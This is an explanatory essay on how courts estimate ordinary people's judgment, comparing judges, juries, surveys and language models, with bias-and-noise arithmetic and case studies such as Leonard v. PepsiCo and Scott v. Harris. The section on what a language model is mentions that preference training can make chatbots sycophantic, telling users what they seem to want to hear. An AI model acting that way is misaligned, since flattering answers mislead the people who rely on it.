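# Judges, juries and language models as sources of ordinary people's judgment in law

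## Where the law asks what ordinary people think

Many legal rules depend on what an ordinary person would think, expect or understand. A court may have to decide whether a driver took reasonable care, whether an advertisement would mislead a shopper, or what a word in a statute means to someone who has never studied law. Lay judgment is what people without legal training think about such questions. Courts have long estimated it from a judge's own sense of people or from a jury's verdict. Since 2023, researchers and a few judges have also tried asking a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

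*Leonard v. PepsiCo*, a contract case that a federal court in New York decided in 1999, shows how the question of what ordinary people think arises in law and who answers it. *Pepsi & The Harrier Jet* (Mark, 2024) reprints the opinion for a contracts class. PepsiCo ran a promotion that let customers collect points from drink packaging and exchange them for shirts, sunglasses and other branded goods. Its television commercial ended with a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet beside his school, and a caption priced the jet at 7,000,000 points. The catalogue did not list a jet, but it let customers buy extra points at ten cents each. John Leonard raised about $700,000, sent in fifteen original points and a cheque for the rest, and asked for the jet, which cost roughly $23 million. PepsiCo refused, and he sued.

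Part of the case depended on how an objective, reasonable person would have understood the commercial. Judge Kimba Wood decided that question herself. Leonard wanted a jury that included members of the "Pepsi Generation", citing an appeals court's remark that federal judges represent only a "narrow segment" of American society. Wood found no merit in the argument. Leonard also wanted evidence on how PepsiCo had expected viewers to take the commercial, and on whether other people had tried to collect points for a jet. She refused that too, reasoning that others sharing the belief would not make it "any more or less reasonable". She then explained at some length why the commercial was funny, saying that the boy was an improbable pilot, that no school would give a student's jet somewhere to land, and that a fighter plane for $700,000 was too good to be true.

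Wood treated evidence about real viewers as irrelevant, yet several of her reasons were predictions about how viewers would react. She may well have been right, but those predictions were never tested in the case. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025), a study of language models as a source of lay judgment, opens with the case and overstates the importance of this question by presenting it as the only one that decided the outcome. Wood had two other grounds. An advertisement is ordinarily an invitation to customers to make an offer, and the parties had no signed writing, which New York law required for a sale of goods at $500 or more. Leonard would have lost on these grounds even if ordinary viewers had thought the offer of a jet was serious. Still, the worry behind his demand for a jury applies well beyond this case. Judges are unusually educated and legally trained, and they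 may mistake their own reactions for those of ordinary people. Researchers have since tested this elite-intuition problem in experiments.

### The main tests

The reasonable person is best known from negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) explains that this standard separates fault from bad luck, so a defendant who was as careful as a reasonable person would have been in the same circumstances owes nothing, even if someone got hurt. Good intentions do not excuse a defendant who was less careful than that, and personal limitations usually don't either. Courts do compare a seven-year-old with a reasonable seven-year-old, a doctor with a reasonable doctor and a blind person with a reasonable blind person, but they generally make no such allowance for cognitive disability. In 1996, for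 example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied the general standard to a teenager who functioned at the level of a preschooler.

Which traits the reasonable person should share with the defendant is therefore an open question, and lay people have views on it. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg (2026) gave American participants eleven fictional cases, each with fifteen facts about the defendant. Fifty participants picked the facts that would also be true of a reasonable person in the defendant's situation, and on average they picked 59% of them. Another fifty picked the facts that would not be true, and they chose only 6%, nearly all of which were things the defendant had done. People seem to start from the actual defendant and correct the conduct. Yet when another group rated standards a juror might apply, a generic reasonable person scored an average of 68 out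 of 100, while standards tailored to a demographic trait scored 55.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, judges advertisements from the perspective of "a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" (*Policy Statement on Deception*, 1983). If a company aims its message at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the agency takes the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. An advertisement can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so the agency has to know how widely people's readings vary as well as what the typical reading is.

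When judges interpret statutes and contracts, they often look for ordinary meaning, which is what a word means to an ordinary speaker of the language. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, described it in 1899 as what the words would mean "in the mouth of a normal speaker of English". Arbel also quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who suggested during a Supreme Court hearing that the most useful way to settle such a question might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers, though the Court did not do so.

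Evidence law also refers to a reasonable juror. A judge decides what evidence the jury may hear and whether there is enough of it to support a verdict, and must consider what a reasonable juror could make of the evidence for both decisions. Suppose a threatening letter matters only if the defendant wrote it. An American federal judge will let the jury see the letter if jurors could reasonably find that the defendant wrote it. The ordinary person here is deciding the case, and the judge estimates the limits of what such a person could conclude. The other tests are mostly about an ordinary person's typical reaction.

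### When a judge decides alone

A version of the reasonable juror also determines which questions go to the jury. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, the jury decides whether someone took reasonable care if reasonable minds can differ about it, and otherwise the judge decides. The judge usually does so by summary judgment, as Wood did against Leonard, ending the case before trial because no rational fact-finder could find for the losing side.

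This is somewhat circular, because a judge has to estimate lay judgment to decide whether to consult lay people. If the estimate is wrong, there is no jury verdict to expose the mistake. The appeals court that Leonard quoted had seen this danger in a sexual harassment case, where it thought judges lacked the current workplace experience needed to read subtle signals between colleagues. Wood distinguished that case because courts routinely decide how a reasonable person would understand an alleged offer. They do, but that does not show that judges understand commercials for teenagers any better than they understand workplace behavior.

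Judges also decide whole classes of cases alone. American judges decide what a statute means, because that is a question of law. They also ordinarily hear admiralty cases, which concern ships and shipping, without a jury. In England, juries have almost disappeared from civil trials.

### What "reasonable" means

Whether lay judgment should settle any of these questions depends on whether reasonableness is a descriptive, normative or hybrid standard. A court applying a descriptive standard looks for what people actually think or do, while a court applying a normative standard looks for what they ought to think or do. A hybrid standard combines the two. For most of the history of the reasonable person standard, lawyers have disagreed about which kind it is.

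Many trace that figure to an English case about a haystack, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had stacked damp hay near the edge of his land. Over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, and he answered that "he would chance it". The stack ignited by itself, and the fire destroyed Vaughan's cottages. Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, because nobody could say what ordinary prudence required. The lawyer quoted a judge who had admitted that he could not estimate the care a prudent man should take. Chief Justice Tindal replied that individual judgment was "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and held Menlove to the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence". He said that juries had always managed to apply that test, but offered no evidence that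 two juries would apply it in the same way.

Tindal's phrase sounds descriptive, as does Holmes's later phrase, "a certain average of conduct". Jaeger distinguishes two versions of the reasonable person. One is as careful as the average member of the community. The other, which Jaeger calls aspirational, is as careful as the community's best members, at around the ninetieth percentile (a cut-off that Jaeger admits is somewhat arbitrary). If a pedestrian slips on a banana peel that a quarter of passers-by would have noticed, she is not negligent on the average version, because most people would have slipped too, but she is negligent on the aspirational one. Two courts could therefore agree on how people behave and still reach opposite results because they applied different versions.

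What people do can also differ from what they think is acceptable. Many drivers who look at their phones would say it is careless for anyone to do so. A survey of habits could therefore give different results from a survey of opinions, and lay judgment, strictly speaking, refers to people's opinions.

Scalet (2003), in *Fitting the people they are meant to serve*, defends tying the standard to actual conduct because people can then see what the law expects of them, whereas an "empty vessel" lets courts apply their own moral views. The standing objection is that average conduct may be bad conduct. The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic statement of this objection in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey after missing weather warnings, because neither had a working radio receiver. Only one company on that coast made a practice of supplying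 them, but Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure", since an entire trade may have been slow to adopt a new device. This went further than the case required, because by his own account some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was no custom either way.

Hand later expressed a normative test in algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose and sank in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent when its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L), or B < P × L. A $100 railing that removes a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury saves $500 in expected losses, so leaving it out is negligent.

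That calculation does not depend on what ordinary people do or believe. Economically minded scholars have made it the leading account of reasonableness, but it has less influence on actual decisions. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found that Hand mentioned the test in eleven opinions over five decades on the federal bench and applied it in none. In the barge case, Hand left open whether custom should control if an attendant went ashore at night. The lay participants in Jaeger's four experiments considered how other people behave, but never whether a precaution was worth its cost.

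Other normative accounts do not depend on cost. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including the philosopher Arthur Ripstein's view that reasonable conduct follows terms that free and equal people could all accept. It also quotes a blunt judicial rejection of the descriptive reading. English lawyers traditionally picture the ordinary person as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus, and in 2014 the UK Supreme Court called it "misconceived" to have actual passengers testify about what they would have done. On this view, the reasonable man is a standard for the court to apply, so witnesses cannot establish what he would have done. Wood's refusal to hear about other viewers rests on similar reasoning.

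The hybrid reading is probably closest to what courts and jurors do. The *Restatement* treats compliance with custom as evidence of care but not as conclusive, and Tobia's earlier work found that people's idea of a reasonable amount draws on both the average and the ideal. Tobia and colleagues later surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries and found a common core in how they judge reasonableness, across languages and levels of legal training. The hybrid reading gives lay judgment some weight but doesn't specify how much, so a judge would still have to decide that even with a perfect survey.

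Reasonableness leaves all this room for argument because it is a standard, not a rule. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes its content in advance, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves the content to whoever decides the case afterwards. Leonard's claim had to satisfy one of each. To apply the rule about signed writings, Wood only had to look for a signature and needed no theory of how ordinary people think. The legal philosopher John Gardner, whom Tobia and colleagues discuss, argued that standards are meant to return the question from law to everyday reasoning, so that the decision-maker can weigh everything relevant. He thought rules give people clearer guidance but with some loss of justice. Critics answer that standards leave too much to discretion, particularly that of judges.

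### What a language model is

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its prediction errors. A mechanism called attention lets the surrounding words alter how the model represents each word, so that "bank" shifts towards its financial meaning when "money" appears nearby. Arbel thinks this makes models promising for questions of reasonableness, because people judge reasonableness by patterns they have absorbed over a lifetime and cannot easily spell out, and the training text is full of the same patterns. Developers usually train chatbots further on examples of good answers, then reward them for answers that human raters or other models prefer. This later training makes a model follow instructions and respond helpfully, but it can also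 make the model sycophantic, tending to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and narrow the range of views in its answers. A chatbot's answer about what ordinary people think therefore reflects both a vast amount of human writing and the company's later training.

In computer science, "LLM-as-a-judge" usually means using one large language model (LLM) to grade the output of another, for example by scoring a chatbot's answers for accuracy. The phrase has no particular connection with courts.

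## How to measure bias and noise in a source of lay judgment

To measure how accurately a judge, a jury or a language model reflects ordinary people's judgment, a researcher needs a number to compare their answers with. The simplest is the proportion, p, of a stated population that would judge the conduct unreasonable. Suppose a shopkeeper leaves a floor wet for ten minutes without a warning sign and a customer slips. If half the adults in the state would call that unreasonable, p is 0.5.

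The population matters because different groups give different answers. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for American judges, gives the example of a survey about whether shoppers recognise a running shoe by its design. The respondents were people at running events, who probably knew the brands better than most buyers do, so the survey probably overstated how many buyers would recognise the shoe. Similarly, p for the Pepsi commercial might have been quite different for teenagers and adults.

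Defining the target as a share also makes disagreement part of what is measured. If the public divides evenly over the wet floor, better measurement will not remove that division. The division causes error only when a few people's judgments are used to represent everyone's.

### Bias, noise and total error

Bias is the average distance, in one direction, between a source's answers and lay judgment. Noise is unwanted scatter in a source's answers to the same question, whatever their average. Interviewed by Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described bias as the average of error and noise as its variability. The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error: take the distance between each answer and p, square it, and average the squares. It splits exactly into two parts:

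mean squared error = bias² + variance

Noise is measured as a standard deviation, so the variance is the noise squared. Suppose judges guess what share of the public would blame the shopkeeper, and their guesses are 10 percentage points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The mean squared error is then 10² + 15² = 325, and its square root, the typical total error, is about 18 points. Removing only the bias would reduce the error to 15 points, while removing only the noise would reduce it to 10.

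In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divided noise further into three kinds, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises. Level noise is variation in people's average answers, as when one judge gives longer sentences for bank robbery than another. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. Two judges might be equally strict overall, but one is harder on shopkeepers and the other on drivers. Occasion noise is variation within one person. The same judge might excuse the wet floor on Monday and condemn it on Friday.

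Averaging the answers of many judges reduces every kind of noise, but asking one judge the same question repeatedly reduces only occasion noise. That judge's general strictness still affects the average. Running a language model many times is much more like asking one judge repeatedly than like asking many judges.

All this assumes that a true value exists. Kahneman and his co-authors accept that the error equation does not extend to evaluative judgments, whose true value is hard to specify. Under a descriptive standard, the true value is p. If the standard is purely normative, no survey could show that a judge was biased, but researchers could still detect noise, because two judges who decide identical cases differently cannot both be right.

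### One case, every source

In the wet floor example, the share p is 0.5. One person chosen at random says yes or no, which gives an estimate of 100% or 0% and misses by 50 points either way. A judge who only reports a personal reaction also misses by 50 points. With n random people, the standard error (the typical distance between the group's share and p) is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 14 points for a group of 12 and 2.5 points for a survey of 400. Random groups have no bias, so the standard error is their whole error, and halving it takes four times as many people.

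Running a language model more times reduces its noise but not its bias, because every session uses the same model rather than a different person. Suppose a researcher runs a model in separate sessions, each with no memory of the others, and 60% of its answers call the shopkeeper unreasonable. Its bias, b, is 10 points. The noise is about 5 points with 100 sessions and half a point with 10,000, but the bias is still 10 points.

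Setting the model's squared bias equal to the variance of a random survey gives a break-even sample size:

n = p(1−p)/b²

A model that is 10 points off is about as accurate as a random survey of 0.25/0.01 = 25 respondents, and one that is 5 points off is about as accurate as a survey of 100. The table applies the same calculation to every source, using the invented figures for the judge from above.

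| Source, when p = 0.5 | Bias (points) | Noise (points) | Total error (points) | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge guessing the share | 10 | 15 | 18 | 8 |
| 12 random people | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Model, 100 sessions | 10 | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| Model, unlimited sessions | 10 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Better model, unlimited sessions | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Random survey of 400 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 400 |

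A model is therefore more accurate than 12 random people if its bias is below about 14 points. To match the survey of 400, its bias would have to be 2.5 points or less. When the public largely agrees, fewer respondents are needed to match a model with the same bias. If p is 0.9, a model that is 10 points off is only as accurate as 9 respondents.

The practical danger is that a large number of simulated answers can make a biased estimate look precise. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give an example in which the true share is 40% and the model leans towards 60%. With six or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval (the range that should contain the true share) is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it is too narrow to include 40%, so collecting more answers makes the result more misleading. They propose testing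 the model on similar questions with known human answers, and increasing the number of simulated answers only as long as the intervals still cover the human result on nearly all of those questions. For yes-or-no questions, they interpret the largest number that meets this condition as the size of the human sample that the model can replace.

### How many respondents current models are worth

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this for sixteen language models. They gave each model a description of a population and a survey question, and usually asked it to estimate the percentage choosing each answer. For a yes-or-no question, their measure reduces to the formula above, with the squared error averaged over many questions. On 961 questions from seven established survey programmes, the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. The best,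 Claude Fable 5.2, would typically be about 10 points off on an evenly divided yes-or-no question.

Those surveys were public before the developers trained the models, so a model might remember some results. Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the US General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six programmes. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions that pollsters asked after the models' training ended. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these questions. The higher figures probably reflect geography, because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

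Some crude methods do nearly as well as the weaker models. Assuming that every answer is equally popular is as accurate as surveying 4 respondents. Using another population's answer to the same question is as accurate as surveying 10, and it beat all five of the small open models in the study.

These averages can mislead courts, which decide one case at a time. Fable 5.2 did better than its average on three out of four questions, but half of its squared error came from the worst tenth. Consulting other models would not reliably expose the bad answers, because the models made largely the same mistakes. All sixteen combined were worth about 25 respondents, barely more than the best one alone. When the best model was more than five points off, the second best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. If two chatbots give the same answer about the shopkeeper, that is weak evidence that the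 public would give it too.

Bang and colleagues also tried the formula of Huang and colleagues, which requires more certainty and gave roughly half as many respondents. Neither measure comes from questions about reasonable conduct. Most of the new polls concerned politics around one American election, so a model could do better or worse on questions about wet floors than these figures suggest.

### What a verdict leaves out

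The share of people who favour each side is more informative than a verdict. If 60% of the public favours the customer, a random group of 12 will have a majority for the customer about 67% of the time, before any discussion. It will split evenly about 18% of the time and favour the shopkeeper about 16% of the time. Someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether 60% or 95% of the public agreed with it, or whether most of the public disagreed.

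A court that looks only at which side won a survey can't tell how close the result was. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, propose that courts settle disputes over contract wording by surveying a large representative sample and adopting the meaning that a majority supports. They tried the method on five real cases in which courts had struggled. If 60% of the public favours one meaning, a random survey of 400 people will almost always identify it. If 52% favours it, the survey will put that meaning ahead only about 77% of the time. But the method also reports the vote count, so a judge can see that the result was close.

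Bias affects a yes-or-no answer differently. Suppose again that 60% of the public sides with the customer. If a model is 12 points too low, it will give 48%, and its majority answer will favour the shopkeeper in nearly every large batch of sessions. If it is 12 points too high, its majority answer will be right nearly every time. The accuracy a source needs therefore depends on how far p lies from the legal threshold. Diamond and colleagues make this point in defence of surveys. An election pollster has to tell 49% from 51%, but a court in an advertising case may only need to know whether roughly 20% or 40% of buyers were misled.

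### The human survey as a yardstick

Researchers estimate p by surveying people and then compare the model with the survey, so the survey's errors affect the model's score. A random survey of 400 people that finds 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. If the model reports 60%, its true bias could plausibly be anything from 5 to 15 points, which makes it worth as many as 100 respondents or as few as 11. Bang and colleagues subtract the expected sampling error when pollsters report their sample size.

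That correction assumes a random sample, and few litigation surveys have one. Diamond and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of consumer surveys in American trademark and false-advertising cases use nonrandom samples, now usually drawn from online panels of people who sign up to answer surveys for pay. A panel company can match the public's age, sex and income, but its members may still be unusual in ways that nobody measured. These samples generally work well for comparing people's reactions to two versions of an advertisement, but less well for estimating an exact share, such as p. A larger sample does not fix this, just as running more model sessions does not. A National Geographic Society web survey drew 50,000 volunteers, and its Canadian respondents still differed markedly from those in a random telephone survey.

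Question wording can distort survey results more than sampling does. In one survey that Diamond and colleagues describe, 62% of people picked "to think for themselves" from a list of things children should learn, but only 5% gave that answer when there was no list. In another survey, a shampoo maker's rival asked viewers of a commercial how many brands each woman in a test had tried. The correct answer was one, but four of the five options were higher, and 95% of those who answered chose a higher number. People also tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which has inflated agreement by about 10% across several studies. If that tendency added 10 points to the share who call the shopkeeper unreasonable, a model that estimated p perfectly would appear to be 10 points off, and a model that copied the distortion would appear perfect.

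A further weakness of litigation surveys is that one side usually pays for them. That side does not have to present an unfavourable survey, and its lawyers typically see the results before deciding whether their expert will testify. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a study in which Diamond and David Franklyn questioned 333 attorneys. More than half had commissioned a survey, but only 19.2% of the surveys they reported reached trial. This figure does not show how often lawyers withhold unfavourable results, because many of the other cases may have settled, but it does mean that the surveys in published opinions are a selected group.

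Cost was one of the factors those attorneys weighed. Firm figures are scarce. Arbel cites an estimate of $65,000 for each survey by the US federal government, from a notice published in 2004. Online surveys now cost a small fraction of what surveys conducted by interviewers cost, according to Diamond and colleagues, so using a model may save less than that estimate suggests. Delay can matter more than cost. A federal agency that wants to question ten or more people must get approval from the White House budget office, a process that includes 60 days for public comment.

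Courts took decades to accept surveys. Sixty years ago, American judges still doubted whether they could admit them, partly because the respondents were not in court to testify. Under the rules of evidence, courts now focus on whether the methods were sound, and some judges have treated a party's failure to run a survey as a sign that the results would have hurt its case. Internet surveys later met the same resistance. Bloomberg Law's *Internet Surveys in Trademark Litigation?* cites a Texas federal court that in 1999 called internet evidence "adequate for almost nothing". Online surveys have since become standard in trademark cases.

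Contract disputes are an exception, because judges and juries still usually decide for themselves what the words mean. Their readings can differ even when a lot of money is at stake. In *How To Interpret A Contract?*, Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2018) mention a California appeals court that disagreed with the lower court about a transit contract and reversed a $93 million judgment.

A court can accept a survey as evidence and still find it unpersuasive. In November 2025 a federal court in Washington rejected the Federal Trade Commission's monopoly case against Meta, the owner of Facebook. Giri (2026) recounts in *The wisdom of crowds and reliability of surveys* that the court gave little credit to the agency's consumer surveys because the tone of media coverage seemed to have influenced the answers. Language models also learn from media coverage, so a lawyer could raise the same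 objection to their answers.

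## Judges' guesses about ordinary people

In most disputes about what ordinary people think, nobody runs a survey. A judge reads the papers, decides how a shopper or a driver would see the matter, and writes that no reasonable person would think otherwise. Unless the test is purely normative, the judge is estimating that almost no one would take the losing side's view.

*Becerra v. Dr Pepper/Seven Up*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 2019, is a typical example. Shana Becerra bought Diet Dr Pepper and said the word "diet" had led her to expect that it would help her lose weight. The court ended her case before the two sides had exchanged evidence. It consulted dictionaries, which define "diet" in front of a drink's name as meaning fewer calories, and reasoned that shoppers take the word as a comparison with the regular version. Becerra's complaint described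 a consumer survey, but the judges held that it did not change what reasonable consumers understand the word to mean.

### From one person's reaction to everyone's

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, observe that judges typically rely on their own intuitions as native English speakers when they decide whether a contract has more than one reasonable meaning. Those intuitions are often enough. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, uses the textbook example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Nobody needs a survey to know that the rule keeps out cars and allows a baby carrier worn on the shoulder. A skateboard or a canoe is harder. A judge can't easily tell the easy questions from the hard ones, because an answer that seems obvious to the judge may not be obvious to other people.

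To test how well a dictionary works as an outside check on that feeling, Tobia gave some participants a definition of "vehicle" ("a means of carrying or transporting something") but attached it to an invented word, "ailac", so that they could not rely on what they already knew. Most judges who worked from the definition said it covered the baby carrier, and nearly all said it covered the canoe. Judges who answered from their own understanding of "vehicle" rejected the baby carrier and were divided over the canoe.

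Dictionaries also offer several definitions, so a judge can pick the one that supports a preferred result. Lee and Mouritsen (2021), in *The Corpus and the Critics*, count both dictionaries and judicial intuition among the traditional tools that are inadequate. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, considers the old question of whether judges who cite dictionaries are looking for ordinary meaning or justifying a result they already prefer. Even a sincere judge needs intuition to choose a definition and decide whether it fits.

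A court can follow precedent instead of making its own guess. The next court to consider a diet drink, for example, can cite *Becerra*. This reduces noise, because similar cases get similar answers, but it preserves any bias in the first court's guess.

Earlier decisions can also show that judges disagree about what a text means, and courts differ over whether such disagreement makes the text ambiguous. In 1934 an Ohio appeals court said that conflicting readings by courts in many places were enough to establish that an insurance clause was ambiguous. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers Ohio rejected that argument in a dispute over fumes from a leaking furnace, and found the clause at issue clear regardless of what other courts had thought.

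The last step is projection, in which the judge goes from "I read it this way" to "people read it this way". Arbel quotes the legal scholar Mayo Moran as writing that the reasonable person often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge". Other people do this too. In experiments Arbel cites, people judging someone else's harmful act relied more on what they themselves would have done than on the standard of a reasonably prudent person.

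### Three faults in one complaint

The elite-intuition problem combines three possible sources of error in judges' guesses about ordinary people. Judges may be unrepresentative because they are older, richer and better educated than most people. Legal training may change what seems relevant to them, so that they notice the wording of an exclusion clause where a customer notices the injury. They may also overestimate how many people agree with them, which psychologists call false consensus.

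Background and training tend to push all judges' guesses in the same direction, so they cause bias. False consensus pulls each judge's guess towards that judge's own answer, which varies from judge to judge. Suppose again that the public divides evenly over the shopkeeper's wet floor. A judge who blames the shopkeeper guesses that 70% of people would do so, and a judge who doesn't blame the shopkeeper guesses 30%. The average of their guesses is right, but each is 20 points off, and the customer's case may depend on which of them hears it.

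### Whether judges see things differently

Tobia emailed about 700 American state and federal judges, and 96 completed his experiment, along with 232 students from three leading law schools and 201 laypeople recruited online. Roughly a third of each group said whether each of 25 things was a vehicle, without using a dictionary or other aid. The three groups gave strikingly similar answers and were similarly divided, with about half of each group saying a canoe was a vehicle. The judges were 59 years old on average and the laypeople 37, so neither age nor legal training seems to change people's understanding of a common noun very much. But only about 30 judges, all volunteers, answered without aids, and the question included no facts, parties or law.

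Judges and laypeople differed much more when Solan and colleagues set the question in an insurance dispute. In one story, workers who tested sandblasting equipment breathed in contaminated sand and developed a lung disease. In the other, blasting for a new ski lodge shook and damaged a neighbour's house. Participants had to say whether "pollution" had caused the disease or "earth movement" had caused the damage. The researchers questioned 120 laypeople waiting at a park concession stand, half on each story, and 64 judges at a conference. Laypeople said yes 45% of the time for pollution and 40% for earth movement, while judges said yes 12% and 23% of the time.

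Legal training may explain the gap. Courts generally read unclear insurance terms against the insurer, and the judges read a version in which the policy excluded such losses, so a "yes" would have favored the insurer. Laypeople answered much the same whether a "yes" helped or hurt the insurer. Solan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but other research also suggests that legally trained people approach such questions differently. Jaeger notes that the economist Kip Viscusi found judges more economically rational than laypeople in hypothetical cases about risk, although substantial minorities of the judges were not. Arbel reports that consumers and legal professionals also differ over hidden fees in contracts.

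### What judges expect laypeople to say

A judge with unusual opinions could still be good at predicting other people's. Testing this requires asking judges for predictions, which only Solan and colleagues appear to have done. They asked each judge how many of 100 laypeople would give the same answer as the judge had, then compared these predictions with the answers from the people in the park.

| Judge's answer | Number of judges | Laypeople expected to agree | Laypeople who did agree |
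|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 4 | 74% | 45% |
| Pollution: no | 20 | 50% | 42% |
| Pollution: can't decide | 9 | 43% | 13% |
| Earth movement: yes | 7 | 72% | 40% |
| Earth movement: no | 22 | 61% | 40% |
| Earth movement: can't decide | 2 | 17% | 20% |

On average, the judges overestimated lay agreement by 16.9 percentage points for pollution and 21.8 for earth movement. About half of the pollution figure comes from the nine undecided judges, who thought many laypeople would be undecided too. The twenty who answered "no" overestimated by only about 9 points. They expected 69% of other judges to agree with them but only 50% of laypeople, so they allowed for a difference between the two groups. The judges who answered "yes" overestimated the most in the earth movement story, and nearly as much as the undecided judges in the pollution story. Their error matters because a judge who thinks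 the exclusion applies, and that nearly three-quarters of people agree, may well call its meaning plain and rule for the insurer.

The individual guesses also varied widely, with standard deviations of 22.6 and 19.3 points, so the typical total error was 28 points for pollution and 29 for earth movement. By the break-even formula, a guess from one of these judges was about as accurate as a survey of three people. That figure is rough because each lay percentage came from only 60 people and has a margin of error of about 12 points. The margin doesn't account for the respondents being people in a park rather than a random sample.

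The choice of stories also partly explains the result. Solan and colleagues picked questions on which courts had already disagreed, so anyone who relies on a general sense of how often people agree will overestimate agreement on them. Suppose a judge knows only his or her own answer to a yes-or-no question, and beforehand thought every possible split of public opinion equally likely. The judge's best guess is then that two-thirds of people share that answer. The judges who gave a definite answer guessed between 50% and 74%, which might be about right, or even too low, across all the questions that contracts raise. They failed to recognise that these particular questions divided people, and people are most likely to go to court over questions of that kind.

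Warning judges about false consensus may not help much. In an experiment that Solan and colleagues describe, the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement told students about the bias, and the students still showed it. Later researchers repeated the contract experiment on a larger scale and again found that people overestimated agreement, though the amount varied a good deal by context.

The direct evidence on judges therefore consists of 64 people and two insurance stories. The rest is inferred from judges' own views, as in Tobia's experiment, or from their rulings. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes a growing number of studies that survey ordinary people on questions judges have already decided, to see whether the judges found the ordinary meaning. A mismatch suggests that a judge may have missed it, but a ruling can also rest on precedent or the rest of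 the statute, so it does not show what share of the public the judge expected to agree.

### One video and eight certain justices

The best-known study of this kind concerns a car chase. One night in 2001, police in Georgia caught Victor Harris driving at 73 miles an hour in a 55 zone, and he fled. After about nine miles an officer, Timothy Scott, deliberately rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralysed from the neck down, and he sued Scott for using unreasonable force. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to end the case without a jury trial. The majority thought that video from the police cars so clearly showed Harris endangering the public that no reasonable jury could believe his account. It put the video on the Court's website for people to watch, rather than argue the point at length. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, and thought the video supported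 Harris.

Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, gave about 1,350 American adults a list of the facts that both sides accepted, showed them the video, and asked how far they agreed with a series of statements. The Court had judged the majority view correctly, since 74% said that the danger Harris posed justified ramming his car. But 26% disagreed, and 45% thought the chase had not been worth the risk to the public.

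Black participants, liberals, Democrats and people with egalitarian values were less inclined to side with the officer. On a six-point scale of whether the force was justified, Black participants averaged 3.5 and white participants 4.6. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated a 58% chance that a white, liberal and strongly egalitarian male professor in the Northeast would think the ramming unjustified.

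If 26% of the public disagrees with the Court, a random jury of 12 will include about three such people on average and has a 97% chance of including at least one. Kahan and colleagues conclude that the Court was wrong to call the minority's view unreasonable. They acknowledge that the numbers alone do not establish this, because somebody still has to decide how much disagreement makes a question fit for a jury. They also suggest that the Court could have reached the same result without calling anyone unreasonable, using arguments that do not depend on how many people agree with it. It could have said that different juries would treat similar chases inconsistently, or that elected legislators should decide when the police may chase a driver.

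Kahan and colleagues argue that the majority failed to notice how its own values had shaped what it saw. They did not survey any judges, but infer this from the opinion and from general research on how people's values affect their perception of facts. Their data did test one judge's guess about the public. Stevens, in dissent, had suggested that people who learned to drive on two-lane roads, before modern highways, would find Harris's overtaking less alarming, but the older participants saw no less danger in it than the younger ones did.

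### Judges who see the same case

The *Scott* majority and Stevens disagreed about a single video. To measure noise between judges properly, researchers have to give many judges the same case. They have done this most often with criminal sentences. In a 1974 study, fifty federal judges from New York and nearby states read identical reports on a series of defendants. Their sentences for one bank robber ranged from 5 to 18 years. In a 1981 study, 208 federal judges considered sixteen hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on a prison sentence in only three. The average prison term was 7 years. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein calculate in *Noise* that two judges chosen at random would have differed by 3.8 years on average.

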